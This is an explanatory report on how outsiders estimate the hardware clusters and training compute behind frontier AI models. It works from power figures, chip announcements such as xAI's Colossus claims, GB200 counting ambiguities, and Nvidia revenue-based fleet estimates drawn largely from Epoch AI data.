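# Identifying the hardware cluster behind a frontier AI training run from public evidence

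## What has to be inferred, and the quantities involved

Developers produce a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, through a training run. Thousands of specialized processors work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a very large body of data. The hardware limits how much computation a developer can put into a model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this computation has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and attributes most of the growth to larger and faster groups of chips.

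When a laboratory releases a new model and publishes nothing about the hardware, an outsider can often estimate what machines the laboratory had, because buildings, power lines and cooling plant are hard to hide. It is much harder to learn which of those machines trained the model, and for how long.

This kind of silence is common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosure questions, including how much computation the final training run used, how long it took, the type and number of chips, and which company provided them. Training compute was one of the most opaque subjects, and the average score across all subjects fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. New questions and some new companies in the 2025 edition may explain part of the fall, but some companies did stop giving figures. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported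 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training) for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Publicity helps owners of large systems attract customers and investors. But Pilz and colleagues suggest that owners may also prefer to keep competitors uncertain about their position. Google and the other big cloud companies that design chips for their own data centers have little reason to describe more than a few showpiece systems, and Chinese owners may want to avoid the attention of American regulators, especially if they hold smuggled chips.

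Governments want the figures because some of them have laws that depend on how much computation a model used. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that level, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Regulators can check a developer's own number against an outside estimate. Grid planners need to know how much electricity the sites will draw, and nearby residents have an interest too because they share a grid, and often a water supply, with the sites. Investors and researchers want to know who is ahead and how fast spending is growing. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls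 on Congress to make electricity reporting mandatory, with separate figures for training and inference (running finished models for users), because researchers now have to reconstruct consumption from limited data.

### Chips, clusters and campuses

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. To decide whether an unfamiliar processor qualified, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, fast memory, support for the short number formats common in training, and evidence that somebody had trained a notable model on it.

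A cluster is a set of AI chips on one campus, with network links fast enough for all of them to work on a single training run. A fleet is everything a company owns or rents, at every site. The two are easy to confuse in press reports, but a company with 500,000 chips spread over ten campuses might have no cluster bigger than 80,000 chips, and much of the fleet will be used to answer users' queries.

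Pilz and colleagues considered four ways to define the boundary of a cluster and chose the contiguous campus. Counting only the chips inside one building would split up systems whose buildings share a fast network. A fixed radius, such as two or five miles, would require exact locations, which outsiders mostly lack. A purely functional rule would count any group of chips able to train a large model as one system, regardless of distance, but applying it would require details of network design that owners almost never publish. The campus definition is based more on the available evidence than on the engineering. It has a known weakness, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips at several campuses at once.

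Much of the open data on such sites comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models and hardware. Its GPU Clusters dataset, which grew out of the work of Pilz and colleagues, lists over 500 systems found in research papers, news articles, press releases and existing lists of supercomputers. Epoch AI has since replaced it with the AI data centers hub, which covers fewer but larger sites, 96 by late 2026, and draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. The hub gives a series of dated estimates of each site's power, computing capacity and cost.

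Neither dataset guarantees that the chips in an entry can work together. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) requires a continuous campus but not high-bandwidth networking, which it says clusters only sometimes have. Pilz and colleagues justify including poorly networked systems by arguing that an owner can upgrade the network for perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. The hub defines a site even more loosely, as buildings under about 10 km apart that share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not they are networked.

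### Electrical power

Power is the property of a data center that outsiders can most easily estimate, and it limits how many chips the site can run. Every site has two power figures. IT power is the electrical power available to servers and network equipment, while facility power also includes cooling, power conversion and lighting. The example entry in Epoch AI's *Records* lists 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 288 MW of facility power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, when two buildings were running.

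Dividing facility capacity by IT capacity gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), here 1.4. Companies usually publish an average PUE instead, which is the energy a facility used over a period divided by the energy its IT equipment used. The average tends to be lower because the cooling plant must handle the hottest days, and most days are cooler. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Dividing Abilene's 288 MW by 1.09 instead of 1.4 would give 264 MW of IT power, which is 28 percent too high, and would overstate the number of chips by the same proportion.

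Capacity also differs from consumption. Sites in the hub typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance. An owner who announces "300 megawatts" may mean any of these quantities. Pilz and colleagues, who had owner-reported power for 15 percent of their systems, found no common standard. Some figures seemed to cover only the IT load, and others the entire facility.

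### Computing performance

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. (FLOP/s measures speed, while FLOP measures the amount of work.) The peak depends on the number format, which can use 32, 16 or 8 bits per value. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them each second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers.

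Developers usually do not report which number format they used for training, and a wrong guess doubles or halves the estimated peak. Training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and has since been moving to 8-bit. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, but Pilz and colleagues could not tell when the change became widespread. Nvidia's data sheets can introduce another factor of two, because they normally quote performance "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips values that are set to zero. Epoch's staff halve those figures because, to their knowledge, frontier training runs do not use the mode.

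To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert the speed of a chip or a whole site into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by that of one H100. The unit measures speed, not the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100e and that all its chips are TPUs. A site with more power is not always faster. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

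The unit suits training better than inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but performs comparably on some inference workloads.

### From hardware to training compute

Four quantities, multiplied together, give the total number of operations in a run:

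**training compute = chips used × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that the run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older explainer from Epoch AI, says chips fall short of their peak mainly because they wait for data from memory and from other chips, and because the work rarely divides evenly among them.

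In an invented example with round numbers, a laboratory uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster's peak is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Over a run of 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, the total is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, forty times the European threshold. Errors also multiply, so if an outsider's guesses for the number of chips, the utilization and the duration are each 1.5 times the true value, the estimated total will be more than three times the true total.

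Estimates of training compute use the number of chips and the duration only as a product. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip of that period. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies this by the V100's 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, an assumed utilization of 0.3 and the 86,400 seconds in a day to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The calculation doesn't require the size of the cluster, and the total doesn't help identify the cluster, because 2,500 chips running for one day and 100 chips running for 25 days give the same result.

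The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let developers choose their method, but describe both this multiplication and an alternative that needs no hardware data. For a common type of language model, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is often the better method for an open model because it doesn't require guessing utilization, but developers that don't disclose their chips usually don't disclose parameter and token counts either.

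Even careful estimates of one model's training compute can differ because they count different things. Training compute ordinarily means the final run alone. The Commission also leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments, but it counts the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It allows developers an error of 30 percent. Outsiders' estimates have far wider margins. Epoch's label "confident" means within a factor of three in either direction, and "speculative" means within a factor of about 31. Epoch classes its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as speculative because the training duration and hardware come from secondhand reports.

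### The chain of inference

An outsider who starts without any of the four quantities has to work toward them in steps.

| Step | What the outsider tries to establish | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Where the site is, who owns it, when each building began operating | Capacity |
| Site power | IT power in megawatts | Capacity |
| Chips | Their type and number, and so the site's peak FLOP/s | Capacity |
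| Model | Which developer used the cluster, and for which model | Use |
| Share and duration | How many of the chips worked on the run, for how long, at what utilization | Use |
| Total | Training compute in FLOP | Both |

The capacity steps concern physical objects, and an outsider can check one kind of evidence about them against another. These steps also set a firm upper limit, because a cluster cannot perform more operations in a given number of days than its peak allows. Linking that capacity to an actual run requires knowledge of rental contracts and internal schedules, which leave few public traces. The Omaha entry, for example, lists IT power as 237 MW but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", even though Google owns both the chips and the laboratory. Across the hub, Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites and a user for 71, though it marks some of these as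 only likely or speculative. Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave open who uses it and what portion they use.

If the owner has announced the number and type of chips, an outsider can start from the announcement instead of a satellite image or a permit, and then use the power estimate to check the announced figures.

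## Cluster sizes announced by developers and suppliers

On 25 September 2026, Elon Musk listed the AI chips at both of his Memphis data centers in a post on X. Two weeks earlier, executives at the cloud company Oracle had given a figure for Abilene on an earnings call. An outsider can use statements like these to skip several steps of inference, but must first work out what the number covers. "200,000 GPUs" may mean chips that are ordered, delivered or already running, at one site or many, and speakers often don't specify.

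### From the order to the working cluster

State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, a catalogue of Nvidia systems compiled in October 2026, divides chips into deployed, installing and announced. Orders are the least certain. According to a securities filing, the Indian cloud company Yotta was running 8,192 H100s in late 2025 and had another 10,240 chips on order, which would have more than doubled its fleet. Yotta withdrew the registration behind the filing in January 2026, and nobody has confirmed that the extra chips arrived.

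Delivery is firmer evidence, though delivered chips still need racks, power, cooling and network cables. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and leases them to OpenAI, and the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings. Oracle reported delivering 131,000 GPUs there between June and August 2026, and the index lists them as being installed. That figure covers only one quarter, so it is a minimum for the site. The target for the finished campus is 450,000 GPUs, and a headline about Abilene could use either number.

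SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, formally defines a measure of installed chips in its *S-1/A*, the 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. The measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw", is the number of GPUs in SpaceX's data centers multiplied by the power each one draws. It excludes cooling and other overhead, and SpaceX cautions that it measures neither actual consumption nor utilization.

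The best evidence that a cluster's chips can work together is a job that used all of them. The cloud company Nscale ran a suite of benchmarks across all 64 racks (4,608 GPUs) at its site in Keflavik, Iceland. CoreWeave, another cloud company, entered a system of 8,192 GPUs in MLPerf, an industry test of training speed. Both systems are far smaller than the most publicized clusters.

A total may also include chips on separate networks. The index lists 49,152 H100s for Meta's generative AI development, but Meta's engineers described two clusters of 24,576 each, built around the time of its Llama 3 models. The index's more recent entries for Meta are rental contracts with dollar values but no chip counts.

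The broadest totals cover whole countries. Nvidia announced 260,000 GPUs for South Korea, a figure that combines a government program with purchases by Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. It also combines different products, including the server edition of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 card. The government's part was "up to 50,000", beginning with 13,000. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, has a first phase of 18,000 chips and plans to eventually reach up to 600,000, so mistaking the full plan for the first phase would overstate its size by a factor of 33.

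### Counting GB200s

Nvidia's product names can cause even a count with a clear status to be wrong by a factor of two or more. A GB200 is a "superchip", a module that connects two Blackwell B200 GPUs to one general-purpose Grace processor. Each compute tray holds two superchips, and a GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 trays, so it contains 36 superchips and 72 GPUs.

When someone writes "50,000 GB200 NVL72", the number usually refers to GPUs, and the rest describes the product that contains them. The other readings give very different clusters:

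| What "50,000" counts | GPUs | Racks | Approximate server power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPUs (usual meaning) | 50,000 | 694 | 95 MW |
| Superchips | 100,000 | 1,389 | 190 MW |
| Racks | 3,600,000 | 50,000 | 6,900 MW |

The last column assumes 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, which follows from SpaceX's figure of 210 MW for about 110,000 GB200s.

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, credited xAI's first Memphis site with roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and "~30,000 GB200 NVL72". If a reader took that last number as racks, they would get 2.16 million GPUs drawing about 4,100 MW. The same article puts the whole site at about 300 MW, so anyone familiar with the site would soon notice the mistake. Reading the number as superchips is a harder mistake to notice because the result looks plausible. Compared with reading it as individual GPUs,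 it would add only 30,000 GPUs and about 57 MW to the site's totals.

Power can still help settle the question. SpaceX described the first cluster at Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, as "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors", which could mean either GPUs or superchips. If it meant superchips, each GPU would draw about 0.95 kilowatts, including its share of the server. That is hard to believe for a Blackwell chip, because SpaceX's figures for the older, slower H100 work out at 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts this cluster at 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 for each of the 110,000 processors, which matches the GPU reading.

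Hardware sellers get the names wrong too. SabrePC told customers that a Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack has 36 GPUs, each made of two dies (separate pieces of silicon), but the rack has 72 GPUs and 144 dies. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes the newer GB300 "superchip" as having four GPUs and two Grace processors, twice as many of each as the GB200 module. Under that definition, mistaking a count of GB300 GPUs for a count of superchips would overstate the number of GPUs fourfold.

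Nvidia made its GPU counts more confusing at its GTC conference in 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang apologized on stage and announced that the number in a rack's name would count dies, starting with the next generation, Rubin. The first Rubin rack would be called the NVL144, though it would still have 72 chip packages. CRN's *10 Big Nvidia GTC 2025 Announcements* (2025) explained that Nvidia would now count the two halves of each package as separate GPUs. SemiAnalysis predicted that the change would be "annoying for everyone to understand".

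Nvidia then went back to the old name, NVL72. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, recorded Nvidia using it for the Rubin rack at the CES trade show in 2026, and Nvidia still does. The GPU count in a Rubin order from 2025 therefore needs checking, because "100,000 GPUs" might mean 50,000 packages. The notes to the State of AI Report's index show some of the same confusion, describing GB200s as counted by die but equating one NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs, which is a count of packages.

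### xAI's statements about Colossus

xAI has announced more chip counts than most developers, and many of them can now be compared with later evidence. Its first site, Colossus, opened in September 2024. SpaceX's prospectus gives the first cluster there as about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW, built in 122 days. Nvidia soon publicized a plan to double the number, and Pilz and colleagues recorded 200,000 chips in March 2025, which they thought were probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s.

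Later in 2025, Musk gave a total of 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s, in a post quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI’s ‘Colossus 1’ Supercluster With 230K GPUs*. Anthropic announced "over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs" when it rented the site in 2026, and Musk's September 2026 list again gave 230,000. These figures are consistent, although Anthropic may well have taken its figure from the site's owner.

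The site's use changed more than its size. In 2025 Musk described the 230,000 GPUs as a single supercluster for training Grok. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reports that by the following September he had rented it to Anthropic for inference because its mix of chip generations was inefficient for training.

Musk's statements about Colossus 2 are harder to interpret. In the 2025 post, he wrote that "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s" would start operating there, which could mean a first batch of 550,000 chips or the first part of an eventual 550,000. LatestLY read the post as a plan to deploy 550,000 over five years. The first cluster turned out to have about 110,000.

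| Date | Statement | Epoch AI's estimates for the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Musk: "first batch of 550k" chips to start operating | October 2025: about 110,000 chips, 239 MW of IT power |
| 17 January 2026 | Musk: "First Gigawatt training cluster" operational, 1.5 GW in April | 13 January 2026: still about 110,000 chips, 239 MW |
| Mid-2026 | SpaceX prospectus: two clusters totaling 220,000 chips and 430 MW, at least 220,000 more chips expected | April 2026: about 220,000 chips, 490 MW; June 2026: about 440,000 chips, 946 MW |
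| 25 September 2026 | Musk: 550,000 chips, with up to 660,000 more by year-end | None this recent |

Epoch's estimates are not fully independent, since its staff used the chip counts in the prospectus, but the staff did check the estimates against cooling equipment and on-site turbines. For June, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, both slightly below Epoch's total.

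Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt was premature. An analysis of satellite images reported by 3DTested found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. SpaceX's prospectus gives about 1.0 GW for both Memphis sites together at the end of March, more than two months after Musk's post. Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 MW of that, which leaves at most about 700 MW for Colossus 2. The two clusters that SpaceX describes at Colossus 2 add up to only 430 MW. The remaining 270 MW or so may be chips that were installed but not yet operating, since SpaceX's measure counts installed chips.

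SpaceX also calls itself the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" implies that all the chips can work on one job, but the gigawatt is the sum of two sites, which count as two clusters if a cluster must be on one campus.

Musk's chip counts have mostly been plans that the project had not yet met by the date he implied. If his latest statement is correct, Colossus 2 did reach 550,000 chips by September 2026. Epoch expects the 1.5 GW he promised for April 2026 to arrive in February 2027. An analyst might use his posts as evidence of the planned size and rely on other sources for the date.

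Musk's latest figures rise in multiples of 110,000. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves* reports that he attributes this to the number of fiber-optic cables that fit into a central switch. If so, a total of 550,000 is five network blocks, but the total doesn't show how they are linked.

News coverage added errors. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported in January 2026 that about 550,000 chips were already in use at Colossus 2, five times Epoch's estimate for that month. In September, TecnoAndroid's *Colossus 2, Musk punta su 660.000 GPU Blackwell entro il 2026* gave the year-end target as 660,000, but Musk had meant 660,000 in addition to the 550,000 already there. Tom's Hardware added the figures correctly, but its total of 1.44 million includes Colossus 1 and a December batch that Musk expects only "if we get lucky".

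### Who gives the figure, and why

Developers often announce hardware when they need money. Fortune (2024) covered the launch of Colossus alongside xAI's fundraising, which included a $6 billion round that May and a possible $5 billion from Tesla. By September 2026, the audience for such announcements also included shareholders and customers. SpaceX shares rose 0.4 percent in early trading after Musk's post, and Google's payments to SpaceX were due to reach $920 million a month in October as more capacity came into service.

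A prospectus has the same audience, but securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements in it. SpaceX's prospectus is heavily promotional, but it separates clusters already online from expected ones, gives chip types, and defines how it measures power. Musk's January post contains none of this detail. When the two disagree, the prospectus deserves more weight.

Suppliers know what they shipped, but they announce a customer's cluster to sell more of their products, so they have a strong incentive to count chips they have not yet delivered. TweakTown's *Elon Musk's xAI to double Colossus AI supercomputer power* shows that the publicity for the doubling of Colossus was an Nvidia advertisement for its Spectrum-X networking equipment, with praise from Musk and an xAI spokesperson.

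Buyers of computing capacity tend to announce contracts, often measured in gigawatts. Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom covers 5 GW of future TPUs, and the State of AI Report's index lists no chip count for it. The agreement builds on an earlier Google deal for "well over a gigawatt", and neither company has said whether the 5 GW includes that amount. For Project Rainier, Anthropic's system at Amazon, the index lists 500,000 to one million Trainium2 chips.

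Engineers who publish papers, benchmark results or technical posts usually describe a machine they have run, and they can give an exact chip count, such as Meta's 24,576. But their figures may be old, since a company may not describe a cluster until it has started building the next one.

Newspaper reports, often based on unnamed sources, may be the only lead on a secretive developer. The Wall Street Journal reported a plan for the Chinese company ByteDance to rent 36,000 GB200s at Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. In September 2026 Aolani announced that 22,000 new GPUs would bring its total to "over 48,000" in early 2027. It therefore had roughly 26,000 at the time, so the 36,000-GPU cluster could not yet have existed, though the plan may have been real. State of AI Report removed the entry from its chart.

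### How datasets grade announcements

Each entry in Epoch AI's GPU Clusters dataset has a "Certainty" field and notes. When the sources give a site's power but not its chips, the researchers assume the most likely chip, estimate computing performance from that chip's efficiency, explain their reasoning in the notes and lower the certainty if needed. For systems several years away, they assume that performance per watt will improve by a factor of 1.26 a year. Users can hide clusters with the status "Planned".

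Epoch recommends a processed version of the data that excludes clusters known only from low-certainty rumors, possible duplicates, and systems that may not be in a single location. Pilz and colleagues filtered more strictly for their study of growth trends, keeping only the 389 of their 501 systems that they considered highly certain and confirmed as operational.

The same chips are easily counted twice because several companies can announce them. Oracle, OpenAI, Crusoe and Nvidia can all publicize the Abilene site. Nscale has announced 200,000 GB300s for Microsoft and also reports over 12,600 at a site in Portugal where Microsoft is the customer. The larger figure may already include the smaller one. State of AI Report assigns every chip to its owner or operator and lists renters separately.

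Upgrades cause another kind of double counting. Epoch creates a new record when a cluster's performance grows by more than 20 percent or when most of its chips change, and links the new record to the old one. The 30,000 GB200s added to Colossus 1 raised the number of chips by 15 percent, but each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so performance rose by about 38 percent and the upgrade qualified for a new record. Anyone who adds up all the records without following the links will count the original 200,000 chips twice.

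Epoch estimated in early 2025 that its dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU clusters by computing power. Coverage was 43 percent for Meta, 20 percent for Microsoft, 10 percent for Amazon's cloud business, below 4 percent for Google's TPUs, and only about 2 percent for Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Epoch also withholds the names of Chinese systems and rounds their figures to one significant digit, because it fears that publicity would lead owners to remove information. Even with careful grading, a ranking of developers by announced clusters would therefore favor those that announce more.

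### Checking an announcement

Before using a figure, an analyst can check whether the announcement gives the chip type, count, site, date and status. The last three rows below follow State of AI Report's entries.

| Announcement | Chip type | Count | Site | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX prospectus, first cluster at Colossus 2 | GB200 | About 110,000 | Memphis | Build time of 91 days | Online |
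| Musk, 17 January 2026 | None | None, only "Gigawatt" | Memphis | January 2026 | "Operational" |
| Oracle, 10 September 2026 | None | 131,000 | Abilene | June to August 2026 | Delivered |
| Nvidia on South Korea | Mixed | 260,000 | Whole country | None | Announced |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | Next-generation TPU | None, only 5 GW | None | None | Agreed |

Some details missing from these announcements are easier to work out than others. Epoch could date SpaceX's first cluster to October 2025 by matching the prospectus to a satellite image because SpaceX had named the site. Without a chip type, Oracle's 131,000 GPUs could be equivalent to anywhere from 131,000 H100e if they are H100s to about 330,000 if they are GB200s, though Oracle's delivery dates make the newer chips far more likely. The South Korean total covers more than one site, so an analyst would have to break it down by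 company and location before looking for satellite images.

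## Chip purchases and cloud contracts

Google and Microsoft announce few of their clusters, but they buy chips from companies that publish their revenue every quarter. An analyst can use that revenue to estimate how many AI chips exist and how many of them one company could own. The second estimate is an upper limit on the size of any cluster the company built from its own chips. It leaves out rented chips, for which the best evidence is the contracts between cloud companies and their customers.

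To estimate the size of a customer's fleet from a supplier's revenue, the analyst splits the revenue by chip type, divides by the price of each type to get the number sold, and estimates the share each customer bought. The analyst then subtracts the latest purchases, because chips take time to install. To estimate what the owner can use itself, the analyst also subtracts any chips it rents out.

### From revenue to a number of chips

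Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it took in $102.3 billion from "Compute", mainly AI chips and servers. Nvidia doesn't consistently break this down by product, but its executives describe the mix when they present quarterly results. Epoch AI uses their comments to attribute about 80 percent of the revenue in 2023 and 2024 to the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That would be about $82 billion for the fiscal year. At Epoch's 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, Nvidia would have sold between 2.6 and 3.3 million. Epoch's fleet estimates use a figure of about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

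Prices are the hardest part to estimate, partly because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. An H100 server typically cost about $35,000 per GPU, while reports from late 2024 put the chip alone at $20,000 to $25,000. Blackwell racks also contain networking equipment, whose revenue Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU for GB200s, but calls its choice of range "somewhat unprincipled".

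One statement from Nvidia allows a direct check of Epoch's model. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures are close partly because Epoch adjusted its model after comparing them. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the staff fixed a bug that had made prices too high, found that their Hopper total now seemed to exceed Nvidia's figure, and raised their price assumptions to lower it. The 15 percent shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

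Google's TPUs need a different method because Google doesn't publish what it pays for them. Broadcom supplies the chips, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue. It estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the estimated production cost. For Amazon, the main evidence is the company's disclosure, reported in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Based on their specifications, these chips are equivalent to about 920,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent intervals for most chips, and the upper bound is usually about twice the lower bound.

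### Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales

Pilz and colleagues estimate that Microsoft had 475,000 to 855,000 H100s at the end of 2024. They multiplied low and high estimates of the number of H100s Nvidia had made, 2.5 million and 4.5 million, by 19 percent, the share of Nvidia's revenue that Bloomberg's analysts attributed to Microsoft. The range therefore reflects only uncertainty about Nvidia's production. The lower total is the sum of press estimates that Nvidia shipped 500,000 H100s in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. For the higher total, Pilz and colleagues assumed that Nvidia made an average of about 1 million per quarter in 2024, based on a report that it produced up to 1.5 million in the last quarter.

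Later evidence makes both ends doubtful. If Nvidia had sold only 4 million Hoppers by October 2025, it could hardly have sold 4.5 million by the end of 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, more than the lower-end figure of 475,000, which should also include its 2023 purchases.

The 19 percent is uncertain too. It is a share of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming products that Microsoft presumably doesn't buy in quantity. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of the revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI raises Microsoft's share of those sales to 21 percent. Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If buyers with a discount *d* account for a share *h* of the market, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

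**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5 to 10 percent for the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the largest buyers of data center equipment). These companies account for about half of the market, so the correction factor for discounts is between 1.03 and 1.06. With both corrections, Microsoft's share of the chips is about 22 percent, or roughly 880,000 of Huang's 4 million Hoppers. That is close to the upper end of the original estimate, although Nvidia sold some of the 4 million only in 2025.

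Nvidia's statements limit how far such shares can be wrong. The company doesn't name its customers, but for most quarters of 2025 it said that large cloud providers made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch assumes that this means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and adjusts their shares until they add up to that figure. It also compares these shares with each company's capital spending. Epoch raised Meta's share from 11 percent to about 13 percent because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, while it was expanding its AI work.

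A similar check works for reports of single orders. In 2024, Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, which is a normal price for one GPU. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, or $100,000 each. That is about twice the price per GPU even when buying a full rack. The price would make sense if the 400,000 were superchips with two GPUs each, but the campus would then hold 800,000 GPUs, more than its target of 450,000. Epoch suspects that the $40 billion covers a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

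### From purchases to working chips

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The servers must then reach the data center, where installation can take weeks or months. Epoch AI usually allows one quarter between sale and operation. Because sales are growing so quickly, even this short lag means that a large share of all chips sold are not yet operating. Epoch's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million were operating.

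The lag also varies between companies and over time. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes a lag of a full quarter in early 2025 but only about five weeks by the end of the year. CoreWeave had said it installed more than 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the buildings, and leaving chips that cost $30,000 to $40,000 each in storage would have been expensive.

When a laboratory rents chips from a cloud company, ownership figures count them toward the cloud company's total, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely appear in the ownership data, although both are very large users. Google's fleet is much bigger than what its own laboratory can use, because Google Cloud took about half of the company's AI computing capacity in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models, so not all of it is available to outside developers.

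### The newest fleet estimates

The following estimates are for the end of 2025, with 90 percent intervals where Epoch gives them.

| Owner | Fleet in H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million (4.3 to 5.9 million) | Broadcom's TPU revenue; analysts' split of Nvidia sales |
| Meta | 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million) | Analysts' split of Nvidia and AMD sales; capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 781,000 (758,000 to 805,000), deployed only | Chip counts and power capacity disclosed by the company |
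| xAI | About 550,000, deployed only | Estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases | About 1 million | Nvidia's China revenue; estimates of Huawei's production |

Google's fleet, mostly TPUs, is about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that the five hyperscalers together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

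CoreWeave's interval is much narrower than the others because the company disclosed before its stock-market listing that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. For 2025 it gave only its power capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the chip types from Nvidia's overall sales mix. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that renting out a fleet of that size should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

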